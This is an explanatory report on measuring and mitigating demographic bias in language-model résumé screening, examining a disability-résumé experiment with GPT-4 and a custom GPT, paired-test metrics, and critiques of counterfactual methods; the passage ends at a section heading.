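# Prompt-based mitigation of bias in language-model hiring tools: what "all-equal-or-better" comparisons can and cannot show

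## How language models screen candidates and how their bias is measured

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce text in reply to written input. Employers and their software suppliers use these models to help decide which job applicants get an interview. A model can score a résumé, rank several candidates or write a recruiter a note about one of them. Researchers have found that these outputs can change if a résumé reveals a candidate's sex, race or disability, even when the qualifications stay the same.

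One way to try to reduce bias is to add a few sentences to the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, telling it to evaluate candidates fairly. An *added instruction* is prompt text meant to make a model's evaluations of candidates less biased. The *baseline* is the same model doing the same task without that text. An employer can add an instruction in minutes without retraining the model, but finding out whether it worked takes much longer.

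Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring depend heavily on who runs the survey. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In that survey, 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources. (SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) A few months later, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) put the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a poll of 1,000 human-resources employees. MyPerfectResume sells résumé-building software, so it benefits if applicants believe that AI reads their résumés first. SHRM also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI courses,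 but its 27% looks like the safer estimate. Neither survey's figure separates language models from other kinds of AI.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has asked employers what their tools do. Its *Key findings* (2026) describe software that scores and ranks CVs and written interview answers before a candidate has dealt directly with a person. One company had around 10,000 applications for 100 places. Many of the employers had not fully checked whether the tools' outcomes were biased.

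### What the model does, and where an added instruction goes

In the simplest screening task, the model answers yes or no. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models one job posting and one candidate profile at a time and asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Like most requests to commercial models, theirs had two parts. The *system prompt*, which the tool's operator writes once and reuses for every candidate, told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word. A second message contained the posting and the profile. An added instruction would normally go in the system prompt, so that it applies to all later candidates.

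People who do not write software can get much the same result with a customised chatbot, such as one of OpenAI's "custom GPTs", which let a user save standing instructions through a web page. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) put their added instruction in a custom GPT.

Other tools have the model give a score. The procedure in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) scores each résumé separately against a list of criteria for the occupation, then compares the two scores. Another method is to put two or more résumés into one prompt and ask for a ranking. This is closer to how a recruiter with many applications might use a chatbot, but the answer may depend on which résumé comes first in the prompt. Separate scoring avoids this problem, while a tester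 who wants rankings has to run each pair in both orders.

Models can also assess candidates without deciding whether to hire or reject them. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate a salary for each candidate, list ten suitable job titles and write a recommendation of at most three sentences. Each of these outputs could influence a hiring decision.

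*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for matching software that converts the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers and ranks candidates by how closely the lists agree. The ranking step doesn't follow written instructions, so it cannot act on an added sentence about fairness.

### The paired résumé test

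Ordinary employment statistics cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, and those things might explain any difference in outcomes. By about 1970, researchers in Britain were avoiding this problem by sending employers matched written applications from invented people. Matched applications are now the standard way to measure bias in hiring.

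*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names and half distinctively African-American names, then counted the employers who phoned or wrote to offer an interview. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must account for the difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that the measure is crude, since it stops at the interview offer and some employers may not have noticed the name or connected it with race.

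Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later used this design on a larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. They found, as Keita and colleagues report, that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

Bias is in some ways easier to measure in a model than in an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent each employer four different résumés, since the same résumé under two names might have looked odd, so they had to compare averages across many employers. A model that receives each request separately has no memory of earlier ones, so a tester can submit the same résumé twice with one line changed and compare the two answers directly.

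A *paired résumé test* compares how a model treats two résumés that differ only in chosen details. The *marked résumé* signals membership of the group under study, through a name, pronoun, club or award, and the *control résumé* does not.

Studies differ on which groups the models favour. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through each of their models, changing only the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes more often for White names than for Black names, by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen newer models, released up to April 2026, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that eleven models gave women and racial minorities slightly higher ratings than White men. But when Keita and colleagues asked five models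 for salaries, all five gave the male version of a résumé a higher figure on average, by roughly 1% to 3%. A tester therefore needs a baseline for each model and task, and cannot assume which group is at a disadvantage.

The salary result also shows that a paired test measures the effect of everything that differs between the two résumés, including differences the tester didn't mean to test. In the main experiment, the male and female versions differed in more than name and pronouns. The male ones also included phrases such as "technical lead", and the female ones phrases such as "people manager". Keita and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment on four models in which they varied the gender markers and the phrases separately. With the phrases held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of the four models when the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter,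 but in only one when it cast the model as a senior expert.

### The measures, on a small example

In an invented example, a tester has two versions of an accountant's résumé that differ only in the name of the chess club where the candidate was treasurer. The control résumé lists the Riverside Chess Club, and the marked résumé lists the Riverside Deaf Chess Club. For each of five vacancies, the tester asks a model to score the two résumés separately out of 100, and any candidate who scores 70 or more gets an interview. Then, in a new request, the tester shows the model both résumés and asks which candidate is better, with no ties allowed.

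| Vacancy | Control score | Marked score | Control invited? | Marked invited? | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 | yes | yes | control |
| B | 75 | 75 | yes | yes | marked |
| C | 71 | 66 | yes | no | control |
| D | 64 | 62 | no | no | control |
| E | 88 | 87 | yes | yes | control |

The *score difference* is the average marked score minus the average control score. In this example, the difference is 74 − 76, or −2 points on a scale of 100.

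A group's *selection rate* is the share of its candidates who are chosen, ranked first or invited. For interviews it is 4 out of 5, or 80%, for the control résumé and 3 out of 5, or 60%, for the marked one. The *gap* is the difference between the two rates, 60 − 80 = −20 percentage points. (Percentage points are what one gets by subtracting one percentage from another. In relative terms, the marked résumé gets 25% fewer invitations.)

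Only vacancy C contributes to the gap, because it is the only one where the two résumés got different answers. The same holds in a large test. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs in which only the White name got a yes and 443 in which only the Black name did. The difference, 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, gives the 2.12-point gap. In about 94% of pairs, both names got the same answer.

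The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For the marked résumé, it is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. A value of 1 means equal rates. Auditors report the ratio partly because American employment law uses it. The same gap in rates produces a lower ratio when both rates are low. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates differ by 3.2 percentage points, and their ratio is 6.45 ÷ 9.65, or about 0.67. With the same gap between rates of 90% and 86.8%, the ratio would be 0.96.

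In a forced choice between two résumés, the selection rate becomes a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the marked résumé is chosen. Here it is 1 in 5, or 20%. If the two résumés are equally good and the signal has no effect, the win rate should be about 50%.

So the same five vacancies give a score difference of 2 points, an interview gap of 20 points and a win rate 30 points below an even 50%, with no change in the model or the candidates. With a cut-off, a small difference in score makes a large difference in outcome, but only for candidates close to the cut-off. A forced choice counts a one-point lead as a full win. It also counts each win for one résumé as a loss for the other, so a 20% win rate for one means 80% for the other. An impact ratio calculated from the forced choices would therefore be 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the interviews.

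Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect after correction for the number of tests, but switching between rating and ranking produced effects comparable to those of the names. A test that scores candidates at baseline and ranks them with the added instruction therefore shows very little about the instruction, because the change of format could also account for a difference in results.

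### Why one answer is not enough

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible next one, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a score of 71 one time and 68 the next. At vacancy C, the control résumé would get an interview with the first score and a rejection with the second.

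A setting called *temperature* controls how random the model's choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable option, but its answers to the same prompt may still vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model as two other sources of variation. It recommends repeating tests even at temperature 0.

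Testers deal with this by running many trials. They can send the same pair repeatedly, as Glazko and colleagues did with ten rankings of each, which shows how steady the model is on those two résumés. Or they can use many different résumés and vacancies, as Gao and colleagues did, which shows whether a pattern holds beyond one candidate. A thousand repeats of vacancy C would measure the model's behaviour on that vacancy precisely, but would not show how it treats accountants in general or people in other jobs, such as nurses.

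It also helps to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Keita and colleagues sent each prompt in a small set to one of their models twice, to compare the differences between male and female versions with the differences between two answers to the same prompt. The same check applies when testing an added instruction, since some scores will rise and others fall between any two runs, even without the instruction.

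### Two meanings of "equal or better"

In Glazko and colleagues' disability study, "equal or better" describes the candidates. The marked résumé has every qualification of the control résumé, and perhaps more, so the two form an *equal-or-better pair*. The phrase can also describe a result in which every listed group does at least as well with the added instruction as at baseline. This report calls this requirement the *no-group-worse criterion*.

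## The disability résumé experiment that used an "equal or better" comparison

The phrase "equal or better" comes from a study of how ChatGPT ranked candidates whose résumés implied a disability. According to a University of Washington press release (2024), Kate Glazko, a doctoral student in computer science, was looking for research internships in 2023 when she saw recruiters post online about using ChatGPT to summarise résumés and rank candidates. Glazko and colleagues ran their experiment that winter on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing.

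OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT too, and business customers could use it in custom GPTs only until April 3, 2026, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). The study's numbers are therefore a poor guide to current models, but its design and warnings remain more useful.

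### One CV, with and without four extra items

The researchers started from the real CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science. It listed 49 items over seven pages. They used a real vacancy for a student researcher at a large American software company, open to doctoral students in computer science or a related field. The student had already passed a recruiter's first screen for this job, which the team took as enough evidence that the CV suited it.

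To make a marked résumé, they added four items to the CV:

- finalist for the Tom Wilson Leadership Award
- a $2,000 scholarship
- a place on a student panel at The Bush School
- membership of a national student association

All four items in a version named the same disability. In the deaf version, for example, the association was the National Association of Deaf Students. One of the six versions mentioned only "disability", and the others named depression, autism, blindness, deafness or cerebral palsy. The team chose these five disabilities to differ in how common they are, whether they are visible and what adjustments they might require at work. The control résumé had none of the four items.

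A more usual paired test would have kept all four items in the control résumé and removed only the reference to disability, so that both candidates had a leadership award. Glazko and colleagues instead left the items out of the control. A real applicant who renamed an award might be committing fraud, while leaving it off is ordinary advice that some of the researchers had received themselves. A renamed award might also look more prestigious, because more people could have competed for it. Leaving the items out also made the marked résumé "objectively better", in the researchers' words. Each pair was therefore a strict case of the equal-or-better comparison, and the team counted it as an error whenever the control ranked first.

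The choice meant that the two résumés differed in length and number of honours as well as in the mention of disability, so the team had to check separately whether extra honours alone affected the ranking.

### The prompts and the customised GPT

The researchers adapted their prompts from articles that advised recruiters on using ChatGPT. The first prompt asked the model to explain the job description in layman's terms. The second told the model to act as an experienced hiring manager and rank the two résumés by suitability for the job. The third asked for a detailed list of each candidate's pros and cons.

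They typed all this into the ordinary ChatGPT web page because OpenAI's API did not then let them upload documents for comparison. This matched what recruiters were doing, but it ruled out large-scale testing, and each pair got only ten trials. The paper doesn't report which résumé came first in the prompt or whether the order changed between trials, so the order could have raised or lowered the counts.

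The paper calls its custom GPT the "Disability-Aware GPT". The team created the added instruction with OpenAI's editing tool, which drafts a custom GPT's instructions in conversation with the user. They asked for a GPT that would show no ableist bias (prejudice against disabled people), follow the principles of disability justice (an activist framework), and be committed to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). After many rounds they had an instruction of about 130 words.

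The instruction names the model "Inclusive Insight" and gives it the role of an expert on inclusion who knows about disabled people's experience, is aware that they are under-represented in the workforce, and reviews CVs "through the lens of disability justice and diversity" while advocating fair hiring. Much of the remaining text is about using professional and inclusive language, asking politely for clarification, and making no assumptions about the abilities of users, meaning the people typing the prompts. The instruction contains no rule against ableism, although the team had asked for one. It also doesn't tell the model to disregard disability, or to give a disability-related award the same credit as any other award.

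Glazko and colleagues describe the custom GPT as "trained", which is misleading because, as they note later, they reduced bias with "no difference in training data, only directive".

### First places out of ten

The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, in which the marked résumé came first.

| Marked résumé | GPT-4 without the added instruction | Customised GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 5 | 10 |
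| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Blind | 5 | 8 |
| Deaf | 1 | 9 |
| Cerebral Palsy | 2 | 5 |
| **Total out of 60** | **15** | **37** |

The better résumé came first in only 25% of comparisons at baseline and in 62% with the added instruction. The Deaf résumé gained eight first places, while the Depression résumé gained none. Only the changes for Disability and Deaf were statistically significant. Even with the instruction, the control ranked above the Autism résumé in seven out of ten trials.

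To test how the tools handled identical candidates, the researchers gave each tool two copies of the control résumé ten times. Each tool rated the copies as tied in seven trials and ranked one higher in the other three. In one of GPT-4's three, it rated one résumé the better fit even though its response described the two as identical. Neither tool rated the résumés as tied in any of the 120 comparisons between a marked résumé and the control.

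Glazko and colleagues treated the three failures in ten as GPT-4's ordinary error rate. Against that standard, the control came first significantly too often in the Autism, Deaf, Depression and Cerebral Palsy comparisons, but not in the other two. The standard is awkward because a preference for either copy counts as an error when the résumés are identical, while only a preference for the control counts in the main experiment. A tool that picked a copy at random in three trials out of ten would favour a given copy only once or twice. GPT-4's true rate of wrongly favouring the control was therefore probably lower than three in ten, which makes its baseline results look worse.

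GPT-4 might also have marked down any extra honours, or preferred a shorter résumé. In the spring of 2024 the team tested this by adding the same four items with no mention of disability. The longer résumé came first in all ten trials when the items had no theme, in six when they referred to athletics, and in seven when they referred to Seattle. Some of the remaining trials were ties. In some cases GPT-4 also gave the right reason for its choice, describing the control as "essentially a subset" of the longer résumé.

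GPT-4 did not mark résumés down simply for having extra honours. But the athletics and Seattle results also suggest that coming first in all ten trials was hard for any résumé whose extra items had a theme. Together those two résumés came first in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%, close to the customised GPT's 62% with the disability items. On average, the added instruction brought disability awards up to about the level of athletics awards, although individual disability scores ranged from two to ten. Glazko and colleagues note that OpenAI had updated GPT-4 between the main experiment and this check, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

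### What the models wrote about the candidates

Two of the researchers read the explanations from all 120 comparisons and sorted them into themes. Most often, the four added items seemed to affect how GPT-4 interpreted everything else on the résumé. Although the research on these résumés was the same as on the control, GPT-4 described the Cerebral Palsy candidate's research as centred on "AI for cerebral palsy" and therefore rather narrow. It credited the Deaf candidate with research experience that included working with deaf students.

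The team also counted words in GPT-4's explanations. "Research" appeared 493 times in sentences about marked résumés and 664 times in sentences about the control, and "experience" appeared 376 and 539 times, respectively. "DEI" appeared more often for marked résumés (290 times, compared with 113 for the control), though only one of the four added items was listed under DEI service.

Some of GPT-4's explanations repeated stereotypes. It described the Autism résumé as placing less emphasis on leadership, even though that résumé had one more leadership award than the control. It also wrote that the Depression candidate's focus on DEI and "personal challenges" might detract from the technical side of the job. Glazko noted in the University of Washington's release that the résumé did not mention any challenges.

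Other criticisms were more indirect. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that strengths in DEI might help "in certain organizational cultures", without saying whether this employer had such a culture. The word "commendable" appeared 30 times in GPT-4's explanations and 23 times in the customised GPT's, always about a marked résumé and usually next to a criticism.

The customised GPT produced fewer such remarks but still produced some. It ranked the Disability résumé first in all ten trials, yet at least one explanation included the claim that the candidate's focus on disability justice might mean less experience in other areas of research. Nothing in the résumé supported this claim, but it would leave a recruiter who read it with a doubt about the candidate, and an employer who checked only the rankings would miss it.

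Glazko and colleagues present these texts as the reasoning behind the rankings, but the texts cannot establish that. The model wrote the lists of pros and cons after it had ranked the candidates, and a language model's explanation of its answer may have little to do with how it produced it. The third prompt also required cons for both candidates, so the model had to criticise each. The explanations are better evidence of what a recruiter would read than of why the control came first.

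The researchers also noticed that no explanation mentioned the cost of employing disabled people or their grooming, although earlier research had found that employers worry about both. They suggest that models learn from what people are willing to put in writing, and few people would express these worries in writing.

### The warning about "all-equal or better"

In an ethics section near the end of the paper, the team warns that its "all-equal or better" comparison "does not capture the realities of some disabled jobseekers". Some disabled people have fewer qualifications because schools, universities and earlier employers excluded them, and a test in which the disabled candidate always has the stronger CV does not represent them. The team adds that, without a richer set of cases, it cannot be sure the gains from the custom GPT will be "equitably distributed across all candidates".

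An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GAI-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), used only the term "all-equal". The published version added "or better", which fits the design because the marked résumé had four more honours than the control. It also includes a new limitations section, which states that the study did not examine "all-equal" situations, such as a candidate who keeps a scholarship on the résumé but removes the disability from its name.

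The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one model on a small scale, and they call for hundreds of trials per condition across several models. They note that they included no candidates with more than one disability, or with a disability and another characteristic that attracts discrimination. The experiment also used only one CV and one vacancy, which they do not list as a limit. A sales manager's or nurse's résumé might have produced different results.

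The paper's strongest language concerns depression. The researchers "implore the reader not to talk about the successes" without also "highlighting where our approach did not succeed". They write that they would be dismayed if readers concluded that the custom GPT adequately dealt with GPT-4's bias against disabled people, and they state that it does not. In their view, an employer that used it and ignored the disabilities for which it failed would further marginalize candidates with those disabilities.

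### Slips in the published paper

The paper contains several mistakes. None of them changes the counts in the table, but anyone quoting from the text could easily repeat them.

The paper's text gives the totals as 15 out of 70 and 37 out of 70. The denominator should be 60, because six marked résumés had ten trials each. Including the ten trials with identical résumés gives 70, which lowers the customised GPT's success rate from 62% to 53%. The paper also gives two figures for the number of trials in the whole study. The text has 140, which is correct for two tools each running seven comparisons ten times, but a table caption has 170.

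Glazko and colleagues made a more serious mistake in their statistics. They used a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how far a set of counts lies from what an assumption predicts. A significant result means that chance is unlikely to explain the distance, so it counts against the assumption. The team tested two assumptions about fair treatment, first that the marked résumé has an equal chance of coming first, and second that it always comes first. GPT-4's results differed significantly from both, and the paper correctly concludes that GPT-4 violated them. The customised GPT's results also differed significantly from both, but the paper concludes that both assumptions are "successfully being met".

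The two assumptions cannot both hold, because one predicts 30 first places out of 60 for the disability résumé and the other predicts 60. The customised GPT ranked the disability résumé first 37 times and the control 23 times, which rules out the second assumption without any test. If the tool had chosen at random, a total at least as far from 30 as 37 would occur about 9% of the time, so the total alone is weak evidence against even treatment. The paper's test probably gave a significant result because it took the six versions separately, and the customised GPT strongly favoured one résumé on several of them, sometimes the disability résumé and sometimes the control.

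The paper has two smaller errors. The ethics section describes ChatGPT's responses as most biased against the Depression résumé, but this is true only of the customised GPT. At baseline, the Autism and Deaf résumés did worse. The second error is in the test on the word "DEI". The team meant to account for the marked résumé having three DEI items and the control two, but the published statistic of 5.1 fits an expected ratio of two to one. A three-to-two ratio would give a statistic of about 24, which would make the finding stronger.

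### How others have reported the result

The headline of the university's June 21, 2024 press release said that ChatGPT "is biased against resumes with credentials that imply a disability" and added "but it can improve", as listed by the University of Washington's Center for Research and Education on Accessible Technology and Experiences. The release is more careful than its headline. It uses the correct total of 60, gives the Autism result, and reports that the Depression résumé came first only twice with or without the instruction and that only three of the six marked résumés ranked ahead of the control. It also quotes Glazko's warning that "even with instructions, bias can persist".

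But the release wrongly describes the marked résumés as "identical except for the implied disability", just after explaining that they had four extra credentials. If the résumés had been otherwise identical, a fair tool would have put each first about half the time. Jennifer Mankoff, the study's senior author, argues in the same release that the marked résumé should come first every time, and her argument depends on the extra credentials.

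Later researchers have not always mentioned the depression result, which Glazko and colleagues most wanted readers to know about. In their review of earlier work, Keita and colleagues summarize the study in half a sentence, saying that fairness instructions reduced disability bias. That is correct for the total, but it omits the result for depression.

Newer models still treat disabled candidates differently, though the evidence comes from other kinds of test. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) compared equally qualified candidates who responded differently to an employer's question about disability. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who chose not to answer. Candidates who follow the advice to leave disability off a résumé may therefore still be at a disadvantage if the application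 form asks about it and they decline to answer.

A much larger test, in Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), points to a smaller penalty. It had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations. Among the 20 models with the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be chosen than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, though the direction of the effect varied by model. In past experiments on human employers, the corresponding figure was 41%. In Glazko and colleagues' study, GPT-4's baseline result of 15 first places against 45 amounts to a 67% penalty on the same scale, even though the disability résumé was the stronger one.

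The two studies differ too much for that contrast to measure progress. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's disability status in a block of personal details and included no awards or memberships for a model to misread. They also recorded disability only as yes or no, so their 6% cannot show whether a candidate with depression still fares worse than a deaf one.

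## What a pair of candidates with a known right answer can prove

A tester seldom knows which of two real applicants an employer ought to prefer. Recruiters' ratings and past hiring decisions are poor guides, because they may contain the same bias the tester is looking for. Glazko and colleagues avoided this problem by building pairs in which one CV had everything on the other plus four honours. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into general rules and applied them to thousands of pairs.

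### Two rules for comparing candidates

Castleman and colleagues divide everything on a résumé into qualifications that matter for the job and details that should not matter, such as a name or an unrelated hobby. If R(a) stands for all of candidate a's relevant qualifications, their two rules are:

- If R(a) contains all of R(b) and something more, an evaluator must prefer a.
- If R(a) = R(b), an evaluator must treat a and b as equally qualified.

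In an equal-or-better pair, the marked résumé has every qualification the control has, so one of two rules always applies. If the marked résumé has an extra qualification, it should win every time. If it has none, the evaluator should declare a tie or, when it has to choose, pick each résumé about half the time. A 60% win rate is a serious failure in the first case and close to even treatment in the second, so readers can't interpret the result if the tester reports only that the candidates were "equal or better".

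Three measures follow from the rules:

- *Criterion validity* = correct picks ÷ all pairs in which one candidate is better.
- *Discriminant validity* = ties ÷ all pairs in which the candidates are equal.
- *Over-assessment* of a group = the share of pairs in which the model treats that group's candidate too well. In equal pairs, this means picking that candidate. When that candidate is the weaker one, it means failing to pick the other, so it equals 1 − criterion validity.

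For example, a model might compare 100 pairs in which the White candidate is better than the Black one. It picks the better candidate 80 times, rates the two as equal 15 times and picks the weaker candidate 5 times. Criterion validity is 0.80, and over-assessment of the Black candidates is 0.20, because a tie also rates the weaker candidate too highly. In 100 pairs of equally good candidates, the model rates the two as equal 70 times, picks the Black candidate 18 times and picks the White candidate 12 times. Discriminant validity is 0.70, and over-assessment is 0.18 for Black candidates and 0.12 for White ones.

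### Nine models and 6,809 pairs

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions, mostly in technology and sales. For each one, a language model wrote a basic résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. It also wrote weaker versions that lacked one to three of these, and stronger versions that added up to three qualifications the employer preferred but did not require. To make equal pairs, it reworded the basic résumé. The researchers then gave the two copies names, or awards and posts in professional groups, that suggested a Black or White man or woman.

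Nine models from 2024 and 2025 chose between the candidates and could abstain if the two were equally qualified. The table gives results for five of them. The ranges show how results varied depending on which of two models wrote the résumés, and the last column covers software engineers only.

| Model | Better candidate picked, one qualification apart | Better candidate picked, three apart | Equal pairs called a tie |
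|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

When the candidates differed by one qualification, even the best model failed to pick the better one in 7% to 13% of pairs. Most of these errors were ties. For the median model, 93% of errors were ties, and in the other 7% the model picked the weaker candidate.

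Llama 3.3 70B shows why a tester needs both equal pairs and pairs in which one candidate is better. In a follow-up with real software engineers' résumés from Reddit, it declared a tie in 98% of the equal pairs, but also in 57% of the unequal ones. A model that can hardly tell candidates apart will seldom favour one group over another, so the 98% figure alone does not show that the model is fair.

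The wording of the prompt can push a model in the same direction. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their prompt without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B called 89% of equal software-engineering pairs a tie, up from 37%, but it picked the right candidate in only 69% of unequal pairs, down from 96%. If a tester used only equal pairs, an added instruction that merely made a model more likely to abstain would therefore seem to fix its bias.

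Awards that named a demographic group had a larger effect than candidates' names. In equal pairs with such awards, the models picked White men 14% of the time and the other three groups 22% to 25% of the time. When only the names differed, all four rates were between 10% and 12%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of award, because the White men's awards came from invented bodies such as a "European Men's Professional Association", and a model might respond differently to such an unusual award.

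### From a lost ranking to a finding of bias

When GPT-4 ranked the stronger CV second, Glazko and colleagues took this as evidence of bias against disabled candidates. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The two résumés differ only in the group signal and the extra merit.
2. The extra merit is relevant to the job.
3. A sound evaluator never ranks a candidate below someone with less relevant merit.
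4. This evaluator did.

The candidate therefore lost first place because of the signal. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes similar reasoning as the basis of audit studies in general: if two people differ only in race or gender and a decision-maker treats them differently, "nothing else could explain the difference".

The four premises show only that the evaluator is unsound, not that it is biased. The models that Castleman and colleagues tested often missed the better of two candidates even when both names suggested the same race and sex, so group bias could not explain those errors. Before attributing a failure to bias, a tester therefore has to know how often the model fails when the extra merit comes without the group signal.

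The later check by Glazko and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much mentioning disability lowered GPT-4's score. The model fell 75 percentage points short of a perfect score with disability honours and 35 points short with athletics or Seattle honours. The 40-point difference is a better estimate than the full 75 points, although OpenAI updated GPT-4 between the two tests.

### Is a disability award a qualification?

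Castleman and colleagues classify awards from group-named bodies as irrelevant to the candidate's qualifications, but an appendix describes them as relevant to the candidate's profession. The inconsistency matters little in their experiment, because both candidates in a pair receive an item of this kind. In the disability experiment only one candidate had the honours, so the right answer depends on whether the honours count as qualifications.

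The vacancy in that experiment required enrolment in a doctoral programme and experience in one area of computer science. Its listed preferences included research experience, contributions to research communities, programming languages and fluent English. It did not mention leadership, scholarships or awards. Castleman and colleagues define relevant qualifications as those the employer listed. Under that definition, the four honours add little and the two candidates are nearly equal. But many recruiters would give some credit for a leadership award, and Glazko and colleagues had good reason to expect the same of GPT-4.

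GPT-4's baseline result is poor whether or not the honours count, but the customised GPT's 37 first places out of 60 are harder to interpret. If the honours count, 23 of its rankings were errors, which would mean the added instruction left a large bias in place. If they do not, 37 is slightly better than even treatment, which would mean the instruction removed the average disadvantage. The Depression résumé still did badly on either view.

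The right answer can be disputable even when the job requirements are written down. In one pair that Castleman and colleagues published, one candidate has a computer-science degree from Harvard and the other lists no education. Seven of eight models rated the two equal, which the researchers counted as an error. But the job description asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a candidate with enough experience would meet the requirement without a degree.

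It is also hard to add merit without changing anything else. In another printed example, the stronger résumé gains a computer-science degree and experience with AI tools but loses a line about managing service agreements and project budgets. An employer who valued budget experience could reasonably prefer the résumé meant to be weaker.

### Leaving an award out or renaming it

A tester can make the control résumé by leaving out the disability-related honours or by keeping them under neutral names. The two methods measure different things. Suppose four honours are worth 5 points to a fair evaluator, and a model deducts 3 points for the mention of disability. The résumé that mentions disability still beats a control without the honours by 2 points, so the tester sees no error. It loses by 3 points to a control that has the same honours under neutral names.

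When the control résumé lacks the honours, a loss for the marked résumé is strong evidence of bias, because the penalty must have outweighed real merit. A win is much weaker evidence of fairness, because the honours can outweigh a smaller penalty. The customised GPT ranked the Disability résumé first in all ten trials, but it could still have given those honours less weight than comparable honours unrelated to disability.

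Leaving the honours out does answer the practical question of whether listing a disability award helps or hurts an applicant. A tester can answer both questions with three résumés: one without the honours, one with neutral honours and one with disability honours.

### Can a group signal change on its own?

Some scholars doubt that a tester can change a person's group and hold everything else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes this argument about race. On the view she defends, racial categories come from centuries of practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law rather than from biology, and those practices also shaped what people infer from someone's school, address or job history. If a name changes how a reader interprets the rest of the résumé, the two candidates differ in more than race.

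Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can swap names on applications, but she objects that this treats the signs of race as if they were race itself. She argues that calling a decision discriminatory requires an account of what the category means in a society and a moral view of what is fair there, which no experiment can supply by itself.

The disability experiment may contain an example of what Kohler-Hausmann describes. GPT-4 called the Cerebral Palsy candidate's research narrow, though the control CV listed the same research. A defender of paired tests would say that this is how bias works and that the test detected it. Kohler-Hausmann could reply that it also shows the two candidates never differed in only one respect.

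*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three common responses to the problem. The first is to study the effect of *perceived* race, which a tester can change by changing a name. The second is to treat race as a bundle of components and vary some of them. The third, Kohler-Hausmann's own, is to give up this kind of causal model for discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most causal research takes the first approach and commonly equates the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of their group. If the two are not equivalent, such a study cannot establish or disprove discrimination in the legal sense.

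*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises the worry that no firm boundary separates the features that make up race, which a tester should change, from those that merely accompany it, which a tester should hold fixed. The same practical difficulty arises with disability. A deaf candidate might have attended a university for deaf students, or taken a year out to fight for an interpreter. A tester has to decide whether to include these details in the marked résumé, and the result may depend on that choice.

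The perception-based approach is easier to defend for language models than for people, because the text is the model's only input. A paired test can show that one text is ranked lower than another, and whether an added instruction changes that. But most disabled applicants' applications differ from other applicants' in more than a few lines, so the test cannot show how the tool treats disabled applicants in general.

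### Showing that the test could have found bias

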